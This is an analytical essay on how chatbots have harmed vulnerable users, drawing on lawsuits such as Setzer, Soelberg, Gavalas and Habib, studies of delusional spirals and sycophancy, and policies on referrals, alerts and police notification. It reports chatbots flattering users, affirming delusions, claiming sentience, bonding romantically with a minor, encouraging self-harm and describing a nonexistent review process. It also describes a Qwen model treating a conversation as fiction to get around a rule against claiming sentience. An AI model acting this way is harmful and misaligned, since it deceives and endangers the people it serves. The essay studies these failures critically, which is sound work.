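Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, and they later settled. The New York Times reported in 2024 that when he wrote about suicide, the chatbot told him not to talk that way and said it would die if it lost him. A grader checking whether replies discourage self-harm could pass this one, even though it declares love to a child and makes him responsible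 for the chatbot's survival.

In their last exchange, he promised to come home to the character, and it urged him to do so. A filter that scores each message separately would classify the character's reply as merely affectionate.

Garcia alleges that the character also sent her son sexual messages, and that when he expressed doubts about a suicide plan, it told him his doubts were no reason not to go through with it. If so, that reply encouraged self-harm and would be a failure under almost any safety rule. The product did, however, allow a romance between a 14-year-old and a character. Character.AI accepted American users from the age of 13, and the Times found that it had no specific protections for minors.

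A chatbot can do harm through a series of small, affectionate replies. When a user writes something fond, a model built to stay in character answers in kind. It then describes feelings of its own, which gives the user a reason to return and perhaps to worry about leaving. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the baseline. The first figure is at least partly due to the topic, since the baseline covers every topic, including long stretches on physics or business plans. The second figure is stronger evidence of the pattern, because a fond message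 doesn't call for a claim to be conscious.

### How affirmation removes doubt

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had spent months telling ChatGPT about plots against him. Adams's estate alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and supported his belief that his mother was spying on him. The public excerpts come from videos that Soelberg posted. According to the Associated Press, the videos show no conversation about killing her, so a filter for violent plans would have had nothing in them to flag.

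The alleged replies broke a general rule, but apparently no specific safety rule. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, and agreeing that a printer is a surveillance device is a bad case of it. OpenAI added an explicit rule against encouraging delusions in October, two months after the deaths. The full log could change this assessment, since the excerpts show only what Soelberg chose to film.

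In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether only someone already ill or thinking carelessly could be led into delusion by a chatbot. The model's user is a perfect Bayesian reasoner, meaning that she revises her beliefs in exact proportion to the evidence she thinks she has received.

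The user wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous. They are safe, but she starts with a 50% belief in each possibility. In each round she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of news and reports one. Each piece of news has a 60% chance of pointing towards "safe" and a 40% chance of pointing towards "dangerous", because some headlines are alarming even when vaccines are safe. She believes that the chatbot picks at random, so each alarming report multiplies her odds of "dangerous" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5.

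If she happens to begin with "I'm worried about the flu shot" and the chatbot always supplies support, inventing it if necessary, her belief that the shot is dangerous rises from 50% to 60%. This makes her more likely to voice the worry again. If she does, the next report raises her belief to 69%, and another raises it to 77%. Once she has received twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones, her belief exceeds 99%, the level at which Chandra and colleagues count a "catastrophic" spiral. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each degree of sycophancy. With a chatbot that always flattered, half of the users became certain of the falsehood and half became certain of the truth, depending on what they happened to say first, although the chatbot had no goal of persuading anyone. Even when the chatbot flattered in only one reply out of ten, spirals were significantly more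 common than with an impartial chatbot.

An obvious remedy is to forbid invention. Now the chatbot may report only true news, but it still picks whichever item suits her. If she voices the worry, it can find an alarming item unless both are reassuring, so it succeeds 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she says that vaccines are safe, she hears something alarming only when both items are, which is 16% of the time. Let b be her current belief in danger. The chance that the next report is alarming is then

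0.64b + 0.16(1 − b) = 0.16 + 0.48b.

At b = 50% this comes to 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But the figure rises with her belief, and once her belief exceeds about 71%, more than half of the reports are alarming. Above that level, the chatbot pushes her further from the truth on average, even though it says nothing false. Three more alarming reports than reassuring ones are enough to take her past it. With these numbers and no time limit on the conversation, she has about a 15% chance of becoming 99% certain of the falsehood at some point, compared with less than 1% if the chatbot is impartial.

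Warning a user about flattery reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Chandra and colleagues gave another simulated user full knowledge of how the chatbot might flatter, and let her estimate how often it did. Spirals became much rarer, but with a chatbot that invented evidence, they were still more common than the baseline when it flattered in 10% to 50% of replies. At higher rates they became rarer because she detected the flattery. Flattery from a truthful chatbot was harder to detect, and it caused more spirals in a warned user than flattery with invented evidence.

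The model's weakness is that the user has no source of information except the chatbot. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often spirals happen, but the assumption is more realistic for someone who spends ten hours a day with a chatbot, as Allan Brooks did.

### What other people contribute

The same numbers show why it matters if a chatbot displaces other people. If a friend also gives the user one independent piece of news a day, chosen at random and of the same quality as the chatbot's, the friend's news pulls her towards the truth on average. The truthful flatterer then outweighs it only once her belief in danger passes about 92%, instead of 71%. With two such friends, the flatterer never outweighs their news on average, however strong her belief. This extension simplifies a great deal (friends can be wrong, and people with paranoid beliefs may distrust them), but it suggests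 that losing contact with other people removes what would have stopped a spiral, rather than merely accompanying it.

A chatbot can distance people from their families without telling them to avoid anyone. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. A person who finds his brother tiring after an evening of ready agreement from a chatbot may call him less often. According to the Raine complaint, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only part of him. That remark is more direct, but it would still pass a filter for dangerous content.

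### Advice that is dangerous for one person

In another case, ChatGPT's advice reportedly guided the tapering of a woman's epilepsy medication. Such advice could cause harm without any flattery, and in a single conversation. A general explanation of how people come off these medicines, usually gradually and under a doctor's supervision, is ordinary health information. But stopping or reducing them can bring on seizures, and whether and how quickly a patient can safely reduce the dose depends on the drug, the dose and the patient's history of seizures.

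OpenAI's rules let ChatGPT explain medical options as long as it makes its limits clear and recommends a professional where appropriate. A reply that gave a sensible general schedule and suggested consulting a doctor could therefore comply. Whether the advice in this case complied depends on what the user had told ChatGPT. If she had described her seizures and still received a personal schedule, a reviewer could reasonably call it a breach. If she had given only the name of a drug, the same reply might have been acceptable for most readers but dangerous for her.

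This case is therefore a different kind of evidence from the other three. A filter that scored the entire conversation might detect a slow drift into delusion, but it could not supply a medical history the user had not given. The remedy would be a rule requiring the chatbot to ask about that history before answering.

### What the logs of 19 users contain

Individual cases show that serious harm can accompany replies that break no rule. Moore and colleagues examined 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations to see how much of a harmful conversation consists of such replies. Most of the messages whose model they could identify involved GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067.

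The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 labels, which they reduced to 28 covering sycophancy, delusional content, affection, mental health and talk of harm. They then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, read each message with the three before it and score how well each label fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 counted as a match for most labels, and 9 for the most sensitive ones.

To check Gemini's accuracy, people labelled 560 messages, half of which it had marked as matches. Moore and colleagues report that Gemini agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters. Gemini missed very few matches, but the human majority rejected about four in ten of those it had marked in this sample.

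Some codes held up much better than others. Claims of sentience were right 13 times out of 14. Statements that gave the user or his ideas grand significance were right only 4 times out of 13, though the human raters also struggled to agree on those. This matters for the main results:

| Behaviour of the chatbot | Share of its messages | Machine labels confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
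| Ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarises the user's own words back | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The introduction to the March 2026 preprint puts overall sycophancy at more than 80% of chatbot messages, but the preprint's chart gives more than 70%, as does Moore and colleagues' summary of the published version. Even the lower figure may be too high if many of the labels for significance and summaries are wrong. Plain affirmation, however, is common by any reading.

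The most serious failures were rare by comparison. Of roughly 210,000 chatbot messages, Gemini marked 106 as facilitating self-harm and 179 as facilitating violence, about 0.14% in total, and human reviewers confirmed only 3 in 10 of each kind in the check. A safeguard that removed all of them would have left almost everything the chatbot said unchanged. This fits the second explanation, but it doesn't show that the remaining messages caused the harm, since one reply that endorses a plan can matter more than many compliments.

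Two researchers checked by hand every user message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. The chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of its replies to the suicidal messages, and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Encouraging self-harm plainly breaks the rules. The remaining cases are harder to classify, because a kind reply that doesn't mention getting help may fall short of the rules without anyone noticing.

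For violent thoughts, the March text gives 17% as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, but its chart and the later summary both give 33.3%. The 17% is probably a slip, because 16.7% is the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. According to Futurism, Moore called these exchanges "edge cases" within the group. Only three of the 19 users wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones, so the percentages describe a handful of people. The hand check covered the users' messages but not the chatbot's replies, so the 9.9% and 33.3% depend on codes that did badly in validation.

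### Affection and the length of conversations

Moore and colleagues also report that after a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Claims of sentience had a similar but smaller association with length. These associations suggest but do not establish that affection keeps people talking.

The calculation can't support that reading, because it compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. A message halfway through a conversation has 500 messages after it if the conversation has 1,000, but 10 if it has 20. At a fixed relative position, having more messages left just means that the conversation is longer. So the researchers found only that romantic messages tend to occur in conversations that are about twice as long.

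Affection may well prolong a conversation. Long conversations may also become affectionate, as they do between people, and lonely users may be both more affectionate and likely to talk for longer. A researcher could separate these explanations by counting the messages that follow the first romantic exchange, then comparing that count with the number of further messages in conversations that had reached the same length without one.

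### Whether the chatbot leads or follows

The order of messages is a better test of who influences whom. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same messages from the same number of users to examine whether the chatbot merely echoed delusions that users would have developed anyway.

In the researchers' statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to do the same, and this effect fades with each turn. The effect can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party to its own later messages. Each of these four routes has a strength and a half-life, the number of turns after which half of the effect is gone. The researchers fitted the model with all four routes, then again without the route from chatbot to user. The full version fitted the logs far better, so the chatbot's messages helped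 to predict what the user wrote next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages could predict.

| Route | Initial strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

Users' delusional messages strongly raised the odds that the chatbot would send one too, but this effect vanished almost at once. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker initial effect on its later ones, but that effect accumulated. Five turns later, about a quarter of the chatbot's effect remained, compared with less than a thousandth of the user's, and new delusional messages had usually added to it by then. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier ones multiplied the odds of another delusional message by more than seven.

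On these estimates, a chatbot that has called someone a prophet tends to keep doing so because it has already said it. The usual account of sycophancy, in which a chatbot mirrors its user, does not fully explain this, since a chatbot that only mirrored its user would soon become level-headed if the user did. Mehta and colleagues conclude that testers should check whether a model can recover after a bad reply as well as whether it avoids one.

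The researchers acknowledge that one message can predict later ones without causing them. A long discussion of one theory will produce delusional messages from both sides whether or not either influences the other. The program that labelled each message also read the three before it, so a delusional message could affect the labels of the messages after it and create some of the apparent short-range influence in the model's results. The finding that chatbots affect users is plausible and fits the mathematics of Chandra and colleagues, but it needs a trial in which somebody changes the chatbot's behaviour, which would be unethical for full-blown delusions.

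### The same conversations with newer models

Researchers can vary a model's replies more easily than a person's experience. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from 18 of these users and had current models answer each of the user's messages in turn. The new replies were not added to the conversation, so every model received the same history. GPT-5.1 then checked the new replies for 16 of the behaviours from the log study.

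| Replies | Delusional | Sycophantic | Affectionate or bonding | Facilitate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 is a great improvement, though a smaller one than the first row suggests. The researchers chose the excerpts because they contained bad replies, so almost any second attempt would look better, including one by the same model. GPT-4o's rates fell by nearly half when it answered again, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The original product's memory and hidden instructions, which the rerun lacked, may also have made the first replies worse.

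The last row is most relevant to the second explanation. GPT-5.4 had nearly stopped giving replies that facilitate harm, but about one in five of its replies was still sycophantic and about one in six delusional by the judge's standards. A safety test that checked only for help with violence or self-harm would have given it a nearly perfect score. Other models showed more of both behaviors. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 bonded with the user in 53.4% of replies and facilitated harm in 11.6%.

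Longer histories had a similarly uneven effect. For every 100 earlier messages the researchers added, GPT-5.4's affectionate replies rose by about 6 percentage points and its delusional replies by about 4, while replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4. They found no clear change in sycophancy or in replies that facilitated harm. So replies got worse with length in ways that a filter tuned to dangerous instructions could miss.

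DelusionEval also includes an example of a model using its reasoning to get around a rule. Before replying to a user who spoke of AI sentience, a Qwen model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. Qwen had treated the conversation as fiction, but one of the 19 people in the log study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of the character.

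None of this measures how the replies affected anyone. The users were answering the original chatbot in their next messages, and nobody knows what they would have written to GPT-5.4.

### Experiments with people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first found that chatbots endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than human advisers did. Then, in preregistered experiments with more than 1,600 participants, they randomly varied how affirming the AI was. In one experiment, participants talked through a quarrel from their own lives.

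People who received the affirming version were more certain afterwards that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The AI did not have to say anything a safety filter would block to have these effects.

This is the best evidence that agreeable replies change people, because participants were randomly assigned to receive them, so character or illness can't explain the difference between the groups. However, the harm was small and short-term: a stated unwillingness to apologise, measured soon after the conversation. It is an extrapolation to say that months of such replies can lead a vulnerable person into psychosis. The ratings also suggest a commercial problem, since a company that trains its model on what users prefer will tend to select the behaviour that misleads them.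 Warning users may not help much. In several studies cited by Chandra and colleagues, some users who noticed a chatbot's flattery grew sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

### Who reports harm, and what a better filter could catch

Apart from the experiments, nearly all the evidence from real users comes from people who already believed that a chatbot had hurt them. Many of the 19 users came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion, which is why every log contains delusional thinking. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports from a survey by the Human Line Project, whose chief executive is a co-author of the paper.

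A larger collection of this kind makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of a few people, but it can't show how often the pattern occurs. Like Adler's percentages for Brooks, it also has to be compared with ordinary conversations, so logs of those would help more than another hundred reports.

Defenders of safety filters also argue that a filter could score whole conversations. Weak signals do add up over many replies. Suppose that a chatbot affirms the user in 40% of its replies in ordinary conversations and 65% in harmful ones, and that a filter flags any conversation in which more than half of the replies affirm the user. After 10 replies, it would wrongly flag about 17% of the ordinary conversations and miss about 25% of the harmful ones. After 100 replies, both errors would fall below 2%, if replies were independent and ordinary conversations were all alike.

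Harmless conversations would also score high, including those of novelists, worshippers and people in love. Because dangerous conversations are rare, false alarms would outnumber correct ones, as they would for a detector of suicide risk. Mehta and colleagues propose tracking how influence builds up from one turn to the next, which requires only a yes-or-no label for each message, not its text. But they warn that their present tools are unfit for screening the population or for automatic enforcement.

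Such a filter might have detected the months of agreement about plots in Soelberg's conversations. But his case wasn't a missed detection, because nobody had assigned that job to the filters OpenAI had. A filter also needs a rule to enforce. If one had checked all of Wongbandue's conversation against Meta's standards, as Reuters described them, it would have found no violation.

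## What happens after danger is recognised

If a filter had detected the drift in Soelberg's conversations, it would have produced a score, but saving anyone would have depended on what ChatGPT, a reviewer or a relative did next. In several other cases, people died even though the chatbot or its maker had apparently recognised the danger, or the user had stated it openly.

### Seven referrals in 2,000 pages

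Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025, about two months after he began talking to Google's Gemini. His father has sued Google. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) draws on transcripts that The Wall Street Journal reviewed. Gavalas had no documented history of mental illness, but he and his wife were estranged. According to the lawsuit, he first asked Gemini for help with writing, shopping and travel plans, and early on he also told it about the trouble in his marriage. Within weeks Gemini was calling him its husband. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini sent him on missions to find it a robotic body, and that he told it he had gone armed to a storage site near Miami's airport to meet a truck that never came. When the missions failed, Gemini told him they could be together only if he died.

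Google responds in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". The transcripts partly support this. The Journal's analysis, as relayed in Daily Citizen's *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges*, found at least 12 attempts to break the fantasy and seven hotline messages, one of which evidently arrived after his death. The other six appear in a log of about 2,000 printed pages. Google's statement also omits what Gemini wrote between these interventions. Jargon reports that the scenario resumed after Gemini reminded him that it was a language model playing a role. On the last day, Gemini promised him "No more detours" and later directed him to a hotline a couple of times.

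The family's account also has problems. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* quotes the complaint as saying that Google designed Gemini to "never break character". Gemini broke character at least a dozen times, though it went back into character afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), the complaint also says that "no self-harm detection was triggered", but Gemini offered a hotline, so something must have detected the danger. The claim could still be narrowly true if the model's training produced the referrals and no separate filter was triggered.

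IBTimes UK reports that Google's moderation system had put 38 "sensitive query" markers on his account, which it describes as indicators of self-harm, violence or illegal activity. That would contradict the claim that Google detected nothing, but the markers may not represent 38 recognised warnings. In *Gemini conversation records turn into "a sensitive query"*, a thread on a Google forum, a user says the same label appeared on chats about how to use a note-taking tool. It is also uncertain whether anyone at Google read the conversations. The legal complaint says that nobody did, but Fortune (2026) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was unclear whether the worst of them ever reached human reviewers.

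Gemini's referrals were the planned response to danger, but it failed again each time it returned to the story. It treated the danger as confined to one message, so the next message could resume the romance. Google has since changed part of this. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* describes a redesigned feature that keeps the offer of help visible for the rest of the conversation, and training that teaches Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. The training matters more for someone like Gavalas, because Gemini could still urge a user to die while the offer of help is on screen.

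### From a phone number to a phone call

The case for referral assumes that hotlines help. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres. The callers became significantly less suicidal during the call, and the 380 who were interviewed again within three weeks felt less hopelessness and psychological pain. The study had no comparison group of similar people who did not call, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Whether hotlines reduce the number of suicides is still unclear.

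Those results also concern people who called, whereas a chatbot's referral comes before the call. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied referrals in a randomised trial on Koko, a mental-health app that used classifiers to look for posts by users in crisis. Only 21.8% of the users identified said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app offered. The most common obstacles were wanting just to chat and having thoughts that were too intense. Users randomly assigned to receive a short automated exchange about such obstacles reported 23% higher use of crisis services over the next few hours than those who did not receive it. The size of the effect is uncertain because use was self-reported and fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up.

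The result fits QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), a method that Saltz and Leibowicz describe. It trains ordinary people to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and direct them to it. A banner only directs people to help, but a chatbot could attempt all three steps, and one person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested giving chatbots that role.

Some chatbots have trouble referring users to help. A journalist told several popular chatbots about recent thoughts of self-harm and asked for a hotline number. ChatGPT and Gemini gave suitable numbers on the first try, but others made it harder to find one, and one ignored the message.

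A referral barely affects the user's privacy, because nobody else learns of it, so a company can reasonably show one even when the signs of danger are weak. But the company can count referrals without knowing whether they led to anything, as OpenAI did when it cited more than 100 of them in the Raine case.

### Refusing, and ending the chat

A refusal can keep dangerous information out of a conversation without the user's cooperation. However, the chatbot may also stop engaging with the person when it refuses the request.

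*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that a model was less likely to invite further talk the more suicide risk factors a client had revealed. In the study, 43 American therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, a model whose code and training data are public. Each message revealed one more of seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. The therapists rated 829 replies on whether the model named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to reach out, gave a specific resource and invited further talk. The model also often failed to acknowledge the risk explicitly.

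Judd and colleagues think this withdrawal could make people feel dismissed or abandoned and discourage them from seeking help. They cite clinical research in which asking people about suicide did not prompt suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them, and a review of nearly 50 years of prevention studies in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. This evidence gives good reason to expect withdrawal to do harm, but it comes from treatment by people. The experiment measured therapists' opinions of the replies, and no one at risk took part. It also tested only one model, and every turn added exactly one risk factor, so it cannot separate the effect of increasing danger from that of a longer conversation.

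Ending the chat is a stronger form of the same response. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful if the chatbot could have helped. This objection is serious for a teenager who has told nobody else. It is weaker for someone in a delusional spiral, where the conversation sustains the belief and the chatbot's earlier messages make further delusional ones more likely. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, points out that ChatGPT never ended its 300-hour exchange with Allan Brooks.

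Stopping can still be hard on such users. According to the group's account of another lawsuit, Joe Ceccanti, a 48-year-old from Oregon, came to see his ChatGPT persona as a sentient being called SEL. He quit at his wife's urging, had withdrawal symptoms and a psychiatric break, and received treatment. He later went back to ChatGPT and died by suicide. The break may have come from the illness itself, and one contested case cannot show that quitting caused it. But the case is a reason to offer users some other support when a role-play ends.

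Gemini sometimes tried to end its conversations with Gavalas, but they continued. It might have been better to end the romance permanently and keep talking to him about getting help, speaking plainly and as a machine. None of these studies tested that combination on people at risk.

### How many alerts would be right

Human review, messages to relatives and calls to the police all involve another person, so a wrong flag that leads to one of them does much more harm than one that only shows the user an unwanted banner. The number of wrong flags depends on how rare the danger is.

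OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If these are the people at risk, a detector with 95% sensitivity would correctly flag 95% of them, or 1.14 million. If the detector also had 99% specificity, it would wrongly flag 1% of the other 798.8 million users, or about 8 million people.

| Per week, at 95% sensitivity | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
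|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1.14 million | 1.14 million |
| Wrong flags | 7.99 million | 0.80 million |
| At-risk users missed | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 59% |
| Full-time reviewers needed, at five minutes a flag | about 19,000 | about 4,000 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would make a much bigger difference than finding the remaining 60,000 people, though two in five flags would still be wrong.

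Whether that many wrong flags is acceptable depends on the response. Let p be the share of flags that are correct, B the benefit of acting on a correct flag and C the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm on average if pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently if B/C > (1 − p)/p. The benefit has to be at least seven times the harm at 99% specificity, but only 0.7 times the harm at 99.9%. A hotline banner easily meets both thresholds because C is close to zero. An unexpected call to a parent might meet only the lower one. With a police visit, B is uncertain too, since the visit can go badly even when the flag is correct.

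Human reviewers can raise the share of flags that are correct before anyone outside the company hears of a case. If they confirmed 90% of the correct flags in the first column and dismissed 95% of the wrong ones, 72% of the remaining flags would be correct. There would still be about 400,000 wrong flags a week, and the number of people missed would rise from 60,000 to 174,000 because reviewers would dismiss some correct flags. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is optimistic because both judge the same text, and a bleak short story may fool both. Review would also mean strangers reading millions of private conversations a week, most of them from people who were never in danger.

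Most alerts will be about people who would have lived without one, even when the detector is right that they are at high risk. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. If that held for the people a detector correctly flags, a detector with 99% specificity would send roughly 230 alerts for each person who would otherwise die in that period, and one with 99.9% specificity would send about 50. An alert can still do good without averting a death, by preventing an attempt or getting someone into treatment.

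### Telling someone who knows the user

The strongest argument for alerts comes from families who did not know what a relative had told a chatbot. A 29-year-old American woman who died by suicide in February 2025 had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" persona called Harry. Her parents found the conversations five months after her death. The chatbot had advised her to get more help, but it could not alert anyone. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, asked in a New York Times essay whether a chatbot should have to report such danger to someone who could intervene.

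Reiley also gave the main reason to doubt that alerts would help. Her daughter hid her suicidal thoughts from her human therapist, perhaps because she feared what the therapist might have to do about them. Telling a chatbot had fewer consequences. If the chatbot, Harry, had been able to raise the alarm, she might have hidden them from it too. Judd and colleagues note that people who use chatbots for mental-health support often give privacy and freedom from stigma as key reasons, so alerts could discourage the people they are meant to help from speaking openly. Knowing that someone is in danger is also not always enough to save them. About two months before she died, Reiley's daughter told her parents that she was suicidal.

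Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. OpenAI had introduced parental alerts in the autumn of 2025, so his death is a test of them. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, mostly for homework and hobbies, until he took up Stoic philosophy in January 2026. They allege that over three months it led him from Marcus Aurelius to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, although it knew his age. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the family, says he had no history of mental illness.

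LBCI reports, citing the family's account, that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life at about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March. Nobody alerted his parents, and he died 23 days later. His mother said she had been asleep in the same house.

If the allegation is accurate, there are at least three possible reasons no parent was alerted. His account may not have been linked to a parent's, in which case the safeguard worked as designed but could not send an alert. ChatGPT's filters may have missed the danger by misclassifying the question as philosophical. Or the filters may have flagged it and a reviewer decided that it was not a sign of acute distress, which OpenAI requires before telling a parent. Only the account settings and the company's review records can show which explanation is right. The first would point to the system's most obvious weakness, which is that families with no cause for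 worry are unlikely to have linked their accounts.

There is little evidence that such alerts help. For a 2023 study of software that scans American pupils' school accounts for signs of suicide risk, school staff told RAND researchers that alerts had identified pupils whom nobody had noticed. But the researchers found few studies of how accurate the alerts were or whether the pupils fared better. A parent who gets several false alarms may stop reacting to them, and a teenager may unlink the account after one. Some teenagers are also in danger partly because of the parent who would be alerted.

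The trusted contact feature that OpenAI announced in April 2026 avoids some of this, because an adult user picks the recipient and agrees to the alert beforehand. It helps users who have somebody to name and who set it up before they need it. An isolated user, such as Gavalas in his last weeks, may have nobody to name and may not have set it up in time.

### The threshold for calling the police

Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old from Florida, began using ChatGPT in November 2023 to ask about sports. He died by suicide in August 2025. The lawsuit over his death alleges that ChatGPT told him only "imminent plans with specifics" would go to the authorities. No one came after he later told it what steps he was taking.

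OpenAI said that same month that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. If the allegation is right, the lack of a call was consistent with that policy, but ChatGPT had described a procedure that did not exist for people in his position, much as it invented a human review for Brooks. A suicidal person who believed such a false description might say more in the hope of rescue, or less to avoid it.

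OpenAI has reasons for not calling the police about suicidal users. Hotlines sometimes send emergency services to callers against their wishes, a practice known as active rescue. People with experience of suicidal crisis, and others in the field, told Saltz and Leibowicz that active rescue can go badly, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Police shot Alex Taylor after his father had called them for help. A hotline counsellor can question the caller before deciding, whereas a company with only a chat log has to guess. At 59% precision, about two in five visits would go to someone who was not at risk.

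When the danger is to other people, the case for calling the police is stronger, because the potential victims have no say in the conversation. Fortune reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the account of an 18-year-old in British Columbia for "furtherance of violent activities". About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and some saw the messages as a sign of real violence to come. The company's leaders decided that the activity did not amount to a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. The user later had a second account. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself.

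Nearly every stage that can fail in other cases worked in this one. The system detected the danger, people read the conversations in context, and the company banned the account as its rules prescribed, but those rules did not require it to call the police. Banning an account also stops the company from seeing what its owner is planning, unless it recognises a new account opened by the same person. It is uncertain whether police could have prevented the shooting, since a visit eight months earlier might have found no crime and no grounds to detain anyone. A call would at least have given the information to people with powers that OpenAI lacks.

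Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister threatened to impose changes if the company did not make them. OpenAI then said that it had strengthened its safeguards and revised its guidelines on notifying the police. The procedure it published that April does not require a stated target, means and timing. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and investigators assess serious ones against structured criteria.

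The standard is still an "imminent and credible" risk to others, so the main change is how much evidence a reviewer needs to conclude that a user meets it. That change would probably have made a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case more likely, but reviewers applying the published text could still have judged the danger credible but not imminent.

Lowering the referral threshold brings back the base-rate problem in a more severe form. Suppose that in a given week one user in a million, or 800 people, is planning an attack. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would find 760 of them and wrongly flag about 800,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right. Police could not investigate them all, and most of the people flagged would have written a thriller, an angry joke or a question about the news. Reviewers therefore have to dismiss almost every flag, and they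 will sometimes dismiss a correct one. OpenAI's April post doesn't say how many users it refers or how many referrals turn out to be justified, and outsiders would need both numbers to judge whether it has set the right threshold.

### What New York and California require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

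California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and how many crisis referrals they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

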